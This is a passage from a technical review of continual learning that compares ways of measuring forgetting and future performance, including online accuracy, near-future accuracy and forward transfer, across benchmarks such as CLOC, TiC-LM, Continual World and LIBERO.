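points of average accuracy over that task. For example, if relearning takes 400 steps at 50 points below full accuracy, the cost is $50 \times 400 / 2{,}000 = 10$ points over a 2,000-step task and 1 point over a 20,000-step task. (These figures are invented.) Relearning savings lower this cost by shrinking $s$.

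The calculation also shows when remembering is worthwhile. If every other task is a return, as in the experiment, forgetting lowers accuracy over the whole stream by 5 points with short tasks and by half a point with long ones. If keeping the old task in memory took up capacity and lowered accuracy by one point at every step, remembering would be worthwhile only with short tasks. If the old task also had only a one-in-twenty chance of returning each time, the loss from forgetting would fall to a tenth of those figures. With short tasks that is half a point, so forgetting would be better even for them.

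Forgetting does little harm under three assumptions. First, the task has to return for long enough for the learner to recover. If it returns for just 100 steps, the learner may be about 50 points below full accuracy throughout. Second, the correct answers have to arrive promptly. In the experiment, they come straight after each prediction, but a diagnostic system might wait months to find out which patients were ill, and it would keep making mistakes in the meantime. Third, all errors have to be equally serious, because the average weights them equally. Four hundred steps of poor performance are more serious for a Mars rover returning to terrain it has forgotten how to cross than for a digit classifier.

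### Tasks that share little

Kumar and colleagues shuffled the labels as well as the pixels in their stream so that one task would help little with another and they could isolate the effect of the returning permutation. Their results therefore can't show that forgetting is harmless when tasks have much in common. On rotated digits, for example, a network that has learned to read upright images already has much of what it needs for images tilted by 30 degrees. A learner that reset itself between the two would lose that advantage and do worse on new tasks as well as returning ones.

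How much two tasks share also depends on the learner. Kumar and colleagues point out that a learner without limits could reuse a great deal even here. It could store the images and labels of the first task, then work out only how the next task had rearranged the pixels and labels. For images of 784 pixels, that takes about 6,400 bits for the pixels and 22 for the labels, and each new example would rule out many of the possibilities. Once it knew both rearrangements, it could unscramble each image, find the stored match and answer perfectly. An ordinary network trained by gradient descent doesn't work this way, so the old tasks were nearly useless to it, but forgetting the stored images would have done a lot of harm to a learner that could search its memory.

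The images also repeat. After the first 100 steps of a task, the learner has seen almost all of the 400 images, so its online accuracy mostly reflects how well it has memorised them. It can relearn 400 images quickly, but a skill that must work on unseen images might take much longer to relearn, which would raise $s$ in the sum above.

### Forgetting as inconsistency

Kumar and colleagues define forgetting by what the learner will need. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines it without reference to need or accuracy. The definition starts from the idea that a learner gains no new information from its own predictions. If the learner trains on answers it generated itself, its expectations should stay the same on average, and any drift means that the training has damaged something it had already learned.

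To apply the definition, take a learner just before step $t$ and record what it predicts from step $t+k$ onwards. Then make many copies of it. Each copy answers $k$ inputs by sampling from its own predictions, and trains on those answers as if they were correct. Average the copies' new predictions and compare the average with the original. The *propensity to forget* is

$$\Gamma_k(t) = D\Big(q\big(H^{t+k:\infty}\mid Z_{t-1},H_{0:t-1}\big)\ \Big\|\ q_k^{*}\big(H^{t+k:\infty}\mid Z_{t-1},H_{0:t-1}\big)\Big)$$

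Here $Z_{t-1}$ is the learner's complete state, $H_{0:t-1}$ is the history so far, and $H^{t+k:\infty}$ is the predicted future. The distribution $q$ is the original prediction, $q_k^{*}$ is the average prediction after $k$ updates, and $D$ measures the difference between them. A learner is *self-consistent* over $k$ steps if $q$ and $q_k^{*}$ are identical, so that $\Gamma_k(t)=0$.

A coin makes this concrete. Suppose a learner has seen three heads and one tail. Starting from the assumption that every bias is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $4/6$ for heads on the next toss. If the learner imagines that toss, it gets heads with probability $2/3$ and raises its estimate to $5/7$, or tails with probability $1/3$ and lowers it to $4/7$. The average is

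$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{5}{7}+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{4}{7}=\tfrac{14}{21}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

which is where it started. Now take a cruder learner that remembers only the last toss and gives that side a probability of 90% on every later toss. After a head it says 90% for heads. After one imagined toss, the average is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. Its prediction has drifted although nothing has happened, so by this definition it forgets.

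Sanati and colleagues prove that the result for the first learner is general: exact Bayesian learners do not forget. Let $q(\theta)$ be the probability that the learner gives to hypothesis $\theta$, and $q(x)$ the probability that it gives to the next observation $x$. Bayes' rule changes $q(\theta)$ to $q(x\mid\theta)\,q(\theta)/q(x)$. If the learner draws $x$ from its own predictions, the average of the updated belief is

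$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{q(x\mid\theta)\,q(\theta)}{q(x)} = q(\theta)\sum_x q(x\mid\theta) = q(\theta)$$

The factor $q(x)$ cancels, and the belief returns to its old value. Repeating the step $k$ times changes nothing. The proof holds even if none of the learner's hypotheses is true, but it requires exact updates, which are infeasible for large networks. The equality fails under common approximations to Bayes' rule.

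### Does some forgetting speed up learning?

Every neural network that Sanati and colleagues tested had a propensity to forget that was greater than zero, including networks trained on shuffled data with no change of task. They estimated this propensity using up to 1,000 copies of each network and 40 simulated updates per copy, which was feasible only because most of the networks were very small. In one set of experiments, networks with a single hidden layer learned a wavy curve from 40 points. They varied the training settings and compared the average propensity to forget with the speed of learning, based on the area under the training-loss curve.

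The networks that learned fastest were not the ones that forgot least. Forgetting rose steadily with momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next, but learning was fastest at a momentum of 0.9. Lower settings made the network adapt slowly, and higher ones made training unstable. Among networks with different numbers of weights, the one that learned fastest also forgot more than the minimum. On CIFAR-10, the two kinds of convolutional network had the highest propensity to forget of the four architectures tested, but also the best accuracy.

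Sanati and colleagues conclude that approximate learners need some forgetting in order to adapt. Their results on batch size fit this less well, because larger batches both reduced forgetting and sped up learning until forgetting levelled off. In all of these experiments, a training setting changed both forgetting and learning speed. Momentum, for example, might speed up learning for reasons unrelated to forgetting and increase forgetting as a side effect. The experiments show that the fastest learner isn't always the one that forgets least, but they don't establish whether forgetting makes it faster.

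Gradient descent may explain some of these patterns. When a network trains on answers sampled from its own predictions, the expected gradient of the usual log loss is zero. Drift then comes from the randomness of individual samples, which larger batches average out, and from leftover momentum, which keeps moving the weights in the direction set by earlier data. If this explanation is right, the measure partly detects training noise that has little to do with old tasks.

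### Is this the forgetting that a re-test measures?

Self-consistency and accuracy on old tasks sometimes change together. On a two-task stream of artificial points, the propensity to forget jumped at the boundary between the tasks, where accuracy on an old task also typically drops sharply. But it is easy to find cases where the two measures diverge.

If the Bayesian coin learner's first task consists of ten heads, it then gives heads a probability of $11/12$. If it always names the likelier side, it scores 100% on a test made of heads. The second task consists of 100 tails, which lower the probability of heads to $11/112$. The learner now names tails every time, so its score falls to zero when it is re-tested on the first task. It changed its answer because of the new evidence. It has kept the count of every toss, and its propensity to forget was zero throughout.

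Sanati and colleagues describe a classifier that reverses its answers at every step. Its accuracy on a fixed test would swing between high and low, but they do not count this as forgetting, because the reversals happen in the same way whether the updates are real or simulated.

| Case | Accuracy on an old test | Propensity to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Network crossing a task boundary | Usually falls | Jumps |
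| Bayesian learner whose data change from heads to tails | Falls to zero | Zero |
| Classifier that reverses its answers at every step | Swings up and down | Zero |
| Network improving on shuffled data | Usually rises | Above zero |
| Learner that never updates | Constant | Zero |

A re-test compares a learner's answers with a fixed set of correct ones after real training, so its result combines losses with any improvement from later tasks. The propensity to forget instead compares the learner's predictions after imagined training with its own earlier predictions, regardless of whether either was right. Sanati and colleagues regard accuracy as a partial view because behaviour can change without affecting a score. That criticism is fair when the aim is to measure what training does to a learner's beliefs, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether the learner can still do an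 old task.

Neither measure depends on whether the lost knowledge will be needed. The resetting learner in the permuted-digit experiment would do badly on both, since each reset wipes out its accuracy on old tasks and replaces its confident predictions with near-random ones. Yet with 20,000 steps per task, it answered almost as many questions correctly as the learner that never reset.

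## How can a learner be scored on the data that comes next?

A tester can score a continual learner on future data by testing it on each new item in the stream before training it on that item. This method is called *test-then-train*, and the resulting score is *online accuracy*. The method needs no separate test set or list of old tasks, so it also works on a stream that isn't divided into tasks. Kumar and colleagues used it to score their permuted-digit learners.

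### Test, then train

Each step of the stream goes as follows:

1. The learner receives a new input and predicts its label with its current weights.
2. The tester reveals the correct label and records $a_t = 1$ if the prediction was right and $a_t = 0$ if it was wrong.
3. The tester updates the running average of these results.
4. The learner trains on the item, and the next one arrives.

After $t$ predictions, the running average is

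$$A_t = \frac{(t-1)\,A_{t-1} + a_t}{t}$$

A learner that gets its first four items right, wrong, right and right has running accuracies of 100%, 50%, 67% and 75%. It answers each item before training on it, so memorising past answers helps only if they also fit new items. Deep networks usually answer and then train on a whole batch of items at a time.

The idea comes from statistics. *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026) credits the principle to Dawid, who set it out in 1984 and called it "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". It credits the procedures for data streams that change over time to Gama and colleagues.

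An average over the whole stream responds slowly to changes in accuracy. If a learner gets 90% of its first million items right and then only 50% of the next 10,000, its average falls from 90% to 89.6%. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) lists two common alternatives. A sliding window averages only the most recent results, and a forgetting mechanism gradually reduces the weight of older ones. In this example, the average over a sliding window of 1,000 items would fall to about 50%.

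### Photographs in the order people uploaded them

Online accuracy weights each task by its share of the stream, so it is most informative when the order of the data is realistic. In 2021, Cai and colleagues introduced Continual Localization (CLOC), a stream of about 39 million photographs uploaded to the website Flickr. The learner must predict which of 712 regions each photograph comes from. According to *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023), the images date from 2007 to 2014. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) notes that even ordinary training on shuffled CLOC data gives only 10 to 20% accuracy on held-out images.

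People often upload a whole album from one place, so one photograph's label can reveal the next one's. According to *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022), Cai and colleagues reduced this effect by scoring only the images from the first new album in each batch. Several later papers score every image instead, as does *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, which almost doubles the best accuracy reported before it. Scores from the two versions of the test aren't comparable.

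### When data keep arriving during training

Test-then-train normally pauses the stream until the learner has finished training. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) object that a real service can't pause its incoming data. Their example is a misinformation filter for Twitter, where users posted about 350,000 tweets a minute. If a method took ten minutes to train on one minute's tweets, more than three million new ones would be waiting when it finished.

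In one version of the test, batches arrive at a fixed rate. If a method needs $k$ times as much computation as the stream allows, it trains on only one batch in $k$. It must still make predictions on all the data that arrives in the meantime, using its old weights.

They set the stream's speed so that simple replay could just keep up. At each step, replay trained on 128 new photographs from CLOC and 128 random ones from a memory of 40,000. All the methods started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

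| Method | Computation relative to simple replay | Online accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 1 | 20.3 |
| ACE (different loss for new and stored images) | 1 | 19.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 1.33 | 18.7 |
| RWalk (penalty on weight changes) | 2 | 16.1 |
| PoLRS (three networks with different learning rates) | 3 | 13.6 |
| MIR (selects which stored images to replay) | 2.5 | 11.9 |
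| GSS (selects which images to store) | 6 | 9.1 |

The slower methods might have lost because they trained on fewer images. To check, Ghunaim and colleagues made simple replay skip as many batches as each rival and spend the time on extra gradient steps. Simple replay still beat all of its rivals, though by at most 3.5 points. The researchers also slowed the stream so that every method could train on every batch, and gave simple replay the same computation as each rival. Simple replay then led GSS by 17 points, MIR by 11 and PoLRS by 9.5.

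MIR and GSS were designed to reduce forgetting of old data, which online accuracy doesn't measure directly. The results therefore show that these methods are a poor choice for CLOC under this score, but not that they fail to reduce forgetting. Researchers still use this kind of test. For example, *DuoCL* (2026) allows a fixed amount of computation per time step and scores every batch that arrives, including those the learner skips in training.

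### High scores without looking at the image

Online accuracy can be high for reasons that have little to do with learning. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) built a *blind classifier* that predicts the most common label among the last few items, without using the image. They tested it on CLOC and on a stream of landmark photographs. The landmark stream, introduced in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023), has 10,788 classes and is ordered by upload time.

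On the landmark stream, simply repeating the last label gave 50% accuracy, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. In other words, half the photographs showed the same landmark as the one before. On CLOC, the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Four of the seven methods in the table above scored less than 17%. (The comparison is rough, because those methods received labels in batches of 128.)

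Researchers in data-stream mining had met the same problem before. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a classifier called No-Change, which always repeats the last label. On a widely used dataset of electricity prices it scored 85.3%, while a learner equipped to detect drift scored 81.2%. A measure from 2013, Kappa-Temporal, corrects for this by comparing a learner's accuracy $p$ with that of No-Change, $p_0$:

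$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

The drift-detecting learner gets $(0.812-0.853)/(1-0.853) \approx -0.28$, so it was worse than repeating the last answer.

A deep network can benefit from the same repetition. To show this, Hammoud and colleagues built *OverAdapt*, a learner that uses a fixed network, pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, to turn images into features. It trains only the output layer, always on the newest images. They compared its online accuracy with its retention, measured as the final network's accuracy on held-out images from the whole stream. They call this measure backward transfer, although it is an accuracy, not a change in accuracy. The figures are percentages.

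| Training images | Layers trained | Landmarks, online | Landmarks, retained | CLOC, online | CLOC, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | Output layer (OverAdapt) | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Newest only | All | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Random sample of the past | All | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

OverAdapt beat the best existing method on the landmark stream by more than 30 points, although it had forgotten almost everything by the end. The choice of training images accounted for most of the gain, since training all the layers on the newest images gave nearly the same result.

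OverAdapt uses the images, which is probably why it scores so much higher than the blind classifier. If only a few landmarks have appeared recently, telling them apart is much easier than choosing among 10,788. If the stream is realistic, a service that learned the correct label of each photograph before the next one arrived would benefit from using OverAdapt. But people usually want a landmark classifier for photographs that nobody has labeled, and the 82% is weak evidence of how well OverAdapt would do on those.

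### Testing a fixed distance ahead

Hammoud and colleagues propose *near-future accuracy*, which skips the items straight after the learner's latest training data. The learner trains up to item $t$ and the tester scores it on an item $S$ places further along than usual:

$$a_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_{\theta_t}(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f_{\theta_t}$ is the learner with its weights after item $t$, $x$ is an input, and $y$ is its correct label. The tester averages the results as before. Setting $S = 0$ gives ordinary online accuracy.

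To choose $S$, the tester runs the blind classifier with increasingly large gaps and takes the smallest one at which the classifier does no better than random guessing. A larger gap would also remove the repetition, but the data might have changed more by then. This procedure gave a gap of 256 images for the landmark stream and 16,384 for CLOC. People uploaded an average of 13,000 to 15,000 of the CLOC images a day, so the CLOC gap covers a little over one day.

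With the gap, the accuracy of learners trained only on the newest images fell by about 70 points on the landmark stream and by at least 20 on CLOC. Learners trained on random samples of the past scored about the same as before, and were now much more accurate than those trained only on the newest images.

Hammoud and colleagues then compared five methods, all of which could use all past data. With ten updates per batch on the landmark stream and five on CLOC, CosineFC did best, reaching 38% on landmarks and 16% on CLOC. CosineFC is a replay method that scores each class by the angle between the image's features and the weights for that class. Its retention on landmarks was 77%. With only one update per batch, ACM did best on landmarks, at 29%. ACM looks up the most similar stored images using fixed features.

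They conclude that learners that retain more also do better on near-future data. Knowing what the Eiffel Tower looked like last year helps a network recognise it in new weather or from another angle. But in an experiment on CLOC in their appendix, filling half of each training batch with the newest images and half with random past ones clearly beat purely random sampling on near-future accuracy, though retention was only about half as good. On the landmark stream, the two methods had about equal near-future accuracy, and the mixture again retained less. Some retention helped in these experiments, but the learner that retained most wasn't always the best on new data.

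### What the gap trades away

The gap makes the test less sensitive to fast adaptation. If a stream changes task every 2,000 items and $S$ is 256, about 13% of the scored items come before the learner has trained on any item from the current task. With a gap of 16,384, the test items would come from eight tasks later, so the score would measure how well old learning carries over to new tasks rather than how quickly the learner adapts. In CLOC, a one-day festival could bring thousands of photographs from one town, and a learner that picked up this pattern within an hour would score almost no higher for it.

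This may explain part of the link with retention. When test items are further from the latest training data, recent details help less and broad knowledge helps more, so a longer gap tends to favour learners that remember more. Reporting results for several values of $S$ would show how much the ranking depends on $S$.

The gap also removes patterns that a good learner should use. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) argues that any stream with concept drift, a change over time in the inputs or their correct answers, must have some dependence between its items. Recent items are evidence about which state the stream is in, which helps to predict the next item. For example, after ten digits tilted by 60 degrees, the next one is probably tilted by 60 degrees too. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) also treats dependence over time as something to learn. It tests learners on streams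 of weather, air-quality and power readings, with labels based on measurements such as the current temperature and its change since the last reading.

Whether a link between labels is "spurious" depends on the application. Photographs from one album appear in a run only because of how people upload them, but yesterday's electricity price is a sensible basis for predicting today's. The blind classifier measures how much accuracy the labels alone provide, but its score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

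$S$ can also be interpreted more practically, as a label delay. A learner scored on item $t+1+S$ has trained only on labels up to item $t$, exactly as if every label arrived $S$ items late. If a company's labels take about a day to arrive, it can set $S$ to a day's worth of items and measure the accuracy its users would get.

Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge that they choose the gap to remove links between labels, and that it may leave links between images. They also say it is unclear whether near-future accuracy definitively measures rapid adaptation.

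### Testing on the next period

A tester can also divide the stream by date, train on one period and test on the next. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) does this with Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014. It sorts 7.8 million images by upload date into 11 equal groups and labels 3,300 images in each group except the first. The ten main classes, such as computers, cameras and dresses, change in appearance over the years, and an eleventh class contains background images.

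Under the usual protocol, the tester sets aside perhaps 30% of each period's labelled images and tests the learner on those. Lin and colleagues instead test it on the next period's images, then train it on them. This lets them use all 3,300 labelled images in a period for both testing and training, whereas a 70/30 split would leave 2,310 for training. They found that testing on images from the same period as the training data overstates how well a learner will do in use, when it will be given later photographs. GDumb, which retrains from scratch on a stored sample, did worse than the other baselines on this gradually changing stream.

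Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, extend the test from one period to the next $K$. With $R(i,j)$ again meaning accuracy on period $j$ after training through period $i$, their score over $n$ training periods is

$$\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{j=i+1}^{i+K} R(i,j)$$

These entries lie just to the right of the diagonal of the accuracy matrix, while average accuracy comes from its bottom row. A second version of the score uses the lowest accuracy over the next $K$ periods instead of the mean, for users who can't accept one bad period.

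Their main results come from a simpler test, in which they trained models on data from before a single cut-off date and tested them on everything after it. For example, they trained a network to classify students' gender from American yearbook portraits taken before 1970 and tested it on later ones. The table compares training on all the earlier data at once with training on it in time order. Figures are accuracies in per cent, except for deaths in hospital, where the score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

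| Task | Trained at once, same periods | Trained at once, later periods | Trained in order, later periods | In order with elastic weight consolidation, later periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 44.0 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
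| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Subject of a research paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

Scores on every task were 4 to 18 points lower in later periods. Training in time order helped most with research papers, where the meaning of phrases shifts as fields develop. Yao and colleagues suggest that it makes a model favour the most recent periods, which is useful when change is gradual. Training in time order did much worse on satellite images and on predicting deaths in hospital. Protecting old weights made little difference except on predicting readmissions, where it added four points. However, random variation between runs was large on the hospital tasks.

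### Language models and eleven years of web pages

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this kind, shows most clearly when old data help. Its language models, which had three billion weights, trained on 114 collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024, one collection at a time. Each model trained heavily on the first collection and then on the same, much smaller amount of text from each later one.

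After every round, the researchers tested the model on held-out text from all the periods. The score is the model's log perplexity minus that of a reference model trained on all the months together. Log perplexity is high when a model gives low probability to the words that come next, so a lower score is better. A score of 0.10 means the model's perplexity is about 10% higher than the reference model's.

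They compared training only on the new month with two kinds of replay. One drew half of each round's text from the new month and the other half equally from the earlier months. The other drew equally from every month so far, so by round 100 only 1% of the text was new. The table shows the average scores on earlier months and on all later months, for models trained on 440 billion tokens in total. For software documentation, the scores are averaged over versions instead of months.

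| Test text | Earlier, no replay | Earlier, half replay | Earlier, equal shares | Later, no replay | Later, half replay | Later, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.164 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.048 | 0.000 | −0.025 | 0.013 | −0.011 | −0.022 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
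| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.142 | 0.158 | 0.176 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0.106 | 0.175 | 0.189 | 0.238 |

On general web pages, replay almost eliminated the loss on earlier months but made the models slightly worse on later ones. Equal shares would rank first in a re-test on all past months but last in a test on later months. No replay was also best on the month the model had just trained on, scoring −0.011, compared with 0.007 for half replay and 0.044 for equal shares (lower is better).

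Whether replay helps with a subject depends on how fast the subject changes. Replay helped with mathematics on both earlier and later text, because answers go out of date slowly and the early web pages contained a lot of relevant material. It also helped with NumPy, an old programming library, but hurt on Stack Overflow and on PyTorch, a library released in 2016. It hurt even on earlier versions of the PyTorch documentation, which Li and colleagues explain is because replay filled the training data with pages written before PyTorch existed.

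Later data in the stream sometimes had the same effect as replay. On Wikipedia text, models often did best on a given month's material years after training on that month, even without replay, probably because later web pages repeated many of the same facts.

Half replay with a learning rate that declined over the rounds matched or beat a series of seven models, trained from scratch about two years apart, on almost all the general web measures. It also used fewer tokens, 440 billion compared with 1,160 billion for the series. Retraining still did better in some subjects, including NumPy. Li and colleagues chose their settings using only the first ten months, following Cha and Cho's objection to tuning on the whole stream.

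### What each score requires

| Score | Labels | Order of the data | Task boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on all past tasks | Held-out examples from every old task | Can be artificial | Needed |
| Online accuracy | Each item's label before the next item or batch | Must be realistic | Not needed |
| Near-future accuracy | Every item's label, with a delay of up to $S$ items | Must be realistic | Not needed |
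| Next-period accuracy | A labelled sample from each period | Must be realistic from one period to the next | Calendar dates are enough |

Online accuracy is easy to misread on an artificial stream. If an experimenter presents thousands of 0s and 1s, then thousands of 2s and 3s, a network can score highly by choosing only between the two current digits. The score is correct for that stream, but it depends on how long the experimenter made each pair last. Average accuracy doesn't depend on task length in this way, though task order can still affect what the learner forgets.

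Labels are often harder to get than the data itself. A prediction about which students will stop using their course website next week can't be checked until that week is over, so *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* ties both testing and training to the time when each outcome becomes known.

Some labels never arrive. A bank learns whether applicants would repay a loan only if it lends to them, and the applicants it accepts are not typical of all applicants. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that scoring only the labelled items then gives a biased result. If the bank accepts half of its applicants, and its model is right about 90% of those but would be right about only 60% of the rest, the model's measured accuracy is 90% and its true accuracy is 75%. Waiting longer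 wouldn't correct the error, because the bank will never observe repayments on loans it didn't make. To correct it, the bank would need to lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, or estimate their outcomes from other data.

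## Does remembering old tasks help with new ones?

If learners that remember more also learn new tasks better, someone who cares only about future performance might still want to re-test a learner on old tasks, because the score would help predict how it will do on new ones. Hammoud and colleagues found that learners that retained more of their photograph streams usually had higher near-future accuracy. But in experiments with simulated robot arms, many methods for reducing forgetting made new tasks harder to learn.

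### Robot arms that remember but learn slowly

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated arm on ten tasks, such as hammering, closing a window and unplugging a peg. Training went through the tasks in order, with a million steps on each, and then repeated the sequence. A small network chose the arm's movements based on the positions of the gripper and nearby objects, using a separate output layer for each of the 20 training periods.

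Their measure of forward transfer compares the learner with a fresh one that trains on the same task from scratch:

$$\text{FT}_i = \frac{A_i - B_i}{1 - B_i}$$

Here $A_i$ is the learner's success rate on task $i$, averaged over all of its training on that task, and $B_i$ is the same average for the fresh learner. If the fresh learner averages 60%, a transfer of 0.20 means the continual learner averages 68%, and a transfer of −0.71 means it averages about 32%.

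The table shows averages over 20 runs. Forgetting is the drop in success rate since the end of training on each task. PackNet reserves a share of the network's weights for each task and freezes them after training on that task.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
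| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all old data | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

The two weight penalties nearly eliminated forgetting, but learners using them picked up new tasks more slowly than a fresh network. Two other penalty methods had the same problem, with transfer of about −0.5. PackNet avoided this problem and forgot nothing, but it learned new tasks only as well as plain training, which forgot almost everything. A re-test on old tasks would put the two methods at opposite ends of the ranking.

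Wołczyk and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise the final success rate across all tasks. This favours strong protection of old skills, and weaker penalties might have slowed learning less. The negative numbers are therefore partly a result of tuning the methods for the re-test.

All the methods also did worse than they could have. For each task, the researchers found which earlier task helped most when a network trained on just those two. Transfer from these tasks averaged 0.46, more than twice what any of the methods achieved. Transfer even fell when the ten tasks were repeated, from 0.32 to 0.08 for plain training and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet.

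### Plain training learns best on LIBERO

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in robots that learn by imitation. The benchmark has 130 household tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer, with 50 human demonstrations of each. The main experiments used four sequences of ten tasks. In one sequence the tasks differed mainly in the layout of the scene, in another the object, and in a third the goal. The fourth consisted of longer tasks.

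Forward transfer here means the success rate on a new task, averaged over 11 tests spread across training on that task. The table gives this "learning" score and the later drop in success, averaged over three runs with the same type of network.

| Sequence | Plain, learning | Plain, forgetting | Replay, learning | Replay, forgetting | PackNet, learning | PackNet, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
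| Layouts | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Objects | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Goals | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Long tasks | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Plain training had the best learning score on all four sequences and the worst forgetting. With two other types of network, it again had the best learning score, apart from one tie with replay. Elastic weight consolidation scored much lower on learning, from 0.13 to 0.56. Liu and colleagues suggest that PackNet did poorly on the long tasks because each task gets only part of the network.

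Their score doesn't include a comparison with a fresh learner, so the results don't show whether earlier tasks helped any of the learners. They do show that the protective methods learned new tasks less well than plain training. Pretraining on 90 short tasks also sometimes lowered performance on the long ones.

Robotics researchers continue to measure retention and new learning separately. *LiMoDE* (2026) pretrains on the same 90 tasks and reports forward transfer, the change in performance on old tasks, and a combined score. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) also treat which skills transfer and whether a robot keeps its earlier abilities as separate questions.

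### Testing the features instead of the learner

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, object to the way earlier work measured transfer. A learner that protects its old weights is restricted while it trains on a new task, so a low score may come from the restriction even if its old knowledge is useful. They therefore measure how useful the network's features are for the next task, before the learner trains on it:

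1. The learner finishes training on task $j$.
2. The tester copies the network and freezes its features.
3. The tester trains a new output layer on $k$ labelled images per class from task $j+1$.
4. The accuracy of this temporary classifier on task $j+1$'s test images is the transfer score.
5. The tester discards the copy, and the original learner trains on the full data of task $j+1$.

This is the same linear probing used to test for surviving knowledge of old tasks, but applied to the next task. Chen and colleagues used ResNet50, a 50-layer network, and ran each experiment five times. Split CIFAR-10 had five tasks of two classes each, Split CIFAR-100 had 20 tasks of five, and Split ImageNet had 100 tasks of ten. CIFAR-100 Superclasses had five tasks, each with one class from each of 20 broader groups. CLEAR10 and CLEAR100 kept the same 10 or 100 classes throughout, but each task used photographs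 from a different year.

They then calculated the rank correlation between retention and transfer across all methods and runs. The correlation is 1 if both scores put the runs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| Stream | Random start, k = 5 | Random start, k = 20 | Pretrained, k = 5 | Pretrained, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
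| Split CIFAR-100 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 Superclasses | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| CLEAR10 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| CLEAR100 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Split ImageNet | 0.85 | 0.79 | – | – |

Including the results for $k = 10$, 26 of the 33 correlations were above 0.5 and none was negative. The correlations were weakest on CIFAR-100 Superclasses. Retraining the whole copied network on the $k$ examples, instead of just the output layer, gave broadly similar results.

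### How both results can be true

A network can learn the next task slowly even if its features suit that task. With elastic weight consolidation, for example, the features may be a good starting point, but the penalty pulls the weights towards their old values throughout training on the new task. This penalty applied to the robot arm's training but does not apply to the temporary classifier.

On Split ImageNet, remembering old tasks seems to both help and hinder learning new ones. Networks trained with replay forgot about half as much as those given plain training, and networks that forgot less tended to have better features for the next task. But after full training on each new task, accuracy averaged 69.7% with replay and 72.2% with plain training.

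The right score depends on how the network will be used. If a company releases a model for others to adapt, those users can drop whatever protection it was trained with, so the quality of its features matters most. The Continual World measure is better for a robot that must keep learning without losing its old skills. The two studies also differ in other ways (one trains robots by reward and the other classifies images), so the choice of measure may not fully explain their disagreement.

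### Better memory or more data?

The correlations don't establish that remembering causes better transfer, because the methods had access to different amounts of data. The two that generally forgot least when training began from random weights could train on all the data from earlier tasks. One mixed the old data in, and the other, FOMAML, trained the network so that a few steps on one batch from a task would improve its accuracy on other batches from that task. Plain training used only the current task's data, and replay stored 5 to 50 images per class. A network that trains on more classes at once will probably learn more general features, and it will also do better on its old tasks.

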